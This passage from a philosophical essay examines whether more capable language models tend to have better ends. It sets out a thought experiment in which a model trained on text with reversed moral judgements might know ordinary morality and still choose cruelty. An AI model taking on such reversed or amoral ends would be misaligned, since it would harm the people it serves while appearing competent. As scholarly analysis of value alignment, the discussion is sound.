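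A single dissociation, such as one capable model with terrible ends, refutes the predictive unity thesis only if the thesis says that every better reasoner must have better ends. Most people who hold the thesis probably mean that better reasoners tend to have better ends. Suppose that 60% of weak models and 90% of strong ones have good ends. The weaker thesis would then be true, but among 20 strong models, the chance of finding at least one with bad ends would still be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

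Railton's suggestion allows for some capable models with bad ends, but it implies that training a model to have such ends should damage its other abilities. If a few hours of extra training could give any capable model terrible ends and leave its other abilities intact, that would be strong evidence against his suggestion, even if every model that companies release behaved well.

### Bad reasoners and non-reasoners

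A unity theorist can call a capable model with bad ends a defective reasoner, however good it is at mathematics. This defends the normative unity thesis but gives up the prediction that more capable models will have better ends. If bad ends are enough to make a model a defective reasoner, then no model could be a counterexample, and we can't know whether the next model will reason well until we see how it behaves.

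She can restore the prediction by saying that the defect must show up somewhere else. Perhaps a model with cruel ends will be worse at understanding people, or at noticing when a plan defeats its own purpose. Researchers could test for this, and if they found no other weakness, she would have to admit that the model's only defect was its ends.

Alternatively, she can say that language models are not reasoners in the relevant sense. This reply has some support. Müller and Cannon would want to see whether a model can step back from a task and question its goal, which few benchmarks test. Dung mentions the view that systems trained purely by supervised learning, which teaches them to reproduce given examples, can't have goals at all. If a model only continues text as people would, its bad ends don't result from its reasoning, just as an actor's lines don't result from his.

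A defender of the argument can't dismiss models' lies as mere imitation and also cite the favourable correlations. If language models don't reason, capabilities scores don't measure reasoning, so the first premise of her argument is false. The high correlation between capability and ETHICS scores is then no evidence about whether reasoning improves ends.

She could draw the line within language models, for example by counting only models that work through a problem before answering. This is reasonable if she chooses the criterion before looking at the results. But the results for such models are mixed. Reasoning made some of them recommend honesty more often and made others cooperate less in economic games.

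The reply also weakens the argument from dissociation, though less. If language models have no ends, changing their answers doesn't separate ends from reasoning. But Bostrom's notion of intelligence is instrumental, so his defenders can count a language model as intelligent because of what it can do, whether or not it reasons in a deeper sense, and only have to show that it has goals.

### Two models and a reversed library

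A thought experiment can show where these views differ. Suppose researchers train two models in the same way, Model A on ordinary human writing and Model B on the same writing with every moral judgement reversed. In the stories Model B is trained on, the man who robs his grandmother is admirable and the neighbour who stops him is blameworthy. The facts about chemistry, money and what causes pain stay the same. Both models turn out equally good at mathematics, science and programming.

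If the researchers only swapped the words "good" and "bad", people in the library would still recommend, reward and try to bring about kindness, but call it "bad". Model B would then learn ordinary morality with the two words switched. So the researchers would also have to reverse advice, praise and punishment, and test the model with choices described without moral words.

This is a harder test for the unity thesis than training a model on the writing of a society that accepted slavery, because Model B has no sound moral beliefs to start from. Its moral judgements are the reverse of ordinary ones and fit together just as well, so it can't correct them by looking for conflicts among them. It would have to start from facts, such as that people scream and try to get away when someone hurts them.

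| View | What it predicts about Model B |
|---|---|
| Models get their values from text | It has reversed ends, and more capable versions have them more consistently |
| Orthogonality thesis | A capable model with reversed ends is possible, but the thesis doesn't say how likely it is |
| Dung | It may work out what ordinary morality requires and still have no motive to follow it |
| Railton | It tends to recover ordinary ends, or struggles to become as capable as Model A |
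| Müller and Cannon | It can question its reversed ends if it has general intelligence, but not if its intelligence is only instrumental |
| Petersen | If it has to work out its own goals, it considers what its makers and other people want, and ends up close to ordinary morality |
| Normative unity thesis | If it keeps its reversed ends it is reasoning badly, but the thesis doesn't say whether it will keep them |

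Railton might deny that Model B could become as capable as Model A, so researchers running a real experiment would have to test whether it could. If Model B fell behind, that would support his idea of a common root, but strange text might also be harder to learn from. To check, the researchers could train a third model on a library with every judgement about food reversed, so that critics praise burnt toast. If that model fell behind by just as much, the shortfall would have nothing to do with morality.

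Suppose instead that Model B keeps up and its ends stay reversed however capable it becomes. This would refute the exceptionless form of the predictive unity thesis and count heavily against Railton. It would also suggest that ordinary models have good values mainly because of the text they were trained on. Müller and Cannon could reply that Model B has only instrumental intelligence. Researchers could test this by checking whether it ever questions goals that have nothing to do with morality, such as an order to win a battle that will lose the war. If it readily gave up pointless goals but never cruel ones, their reply would be much less convincing.

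If Model B moved towards ordinary morality as it became more capable, that would be the best evidence yet for the predictive unity thesis. Its training text would have pushed it in the opposite direction, so copying could hardly explain the change. The researchers would still have to check that no ordinary moral judgements remained in that text, because a more capable model would be better at finding and using them. They could test for this by deliberately leaving in different numbers of these judgements. If the model recovered ordinary morality only when many were left in, it would probably be copying.

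Model B might also come to understand ordinary morality without adopting it. It could predict that almost everyone outside its library would object to robbing grandmothers, explain why, and still choose the robbery. It would then be the amoralist Dung describes, and would show that a model can gain moral knowledge through reasoning without gaining good ends. It would get the same score as Model A on a multiple-choice test about what most people consider wrong.
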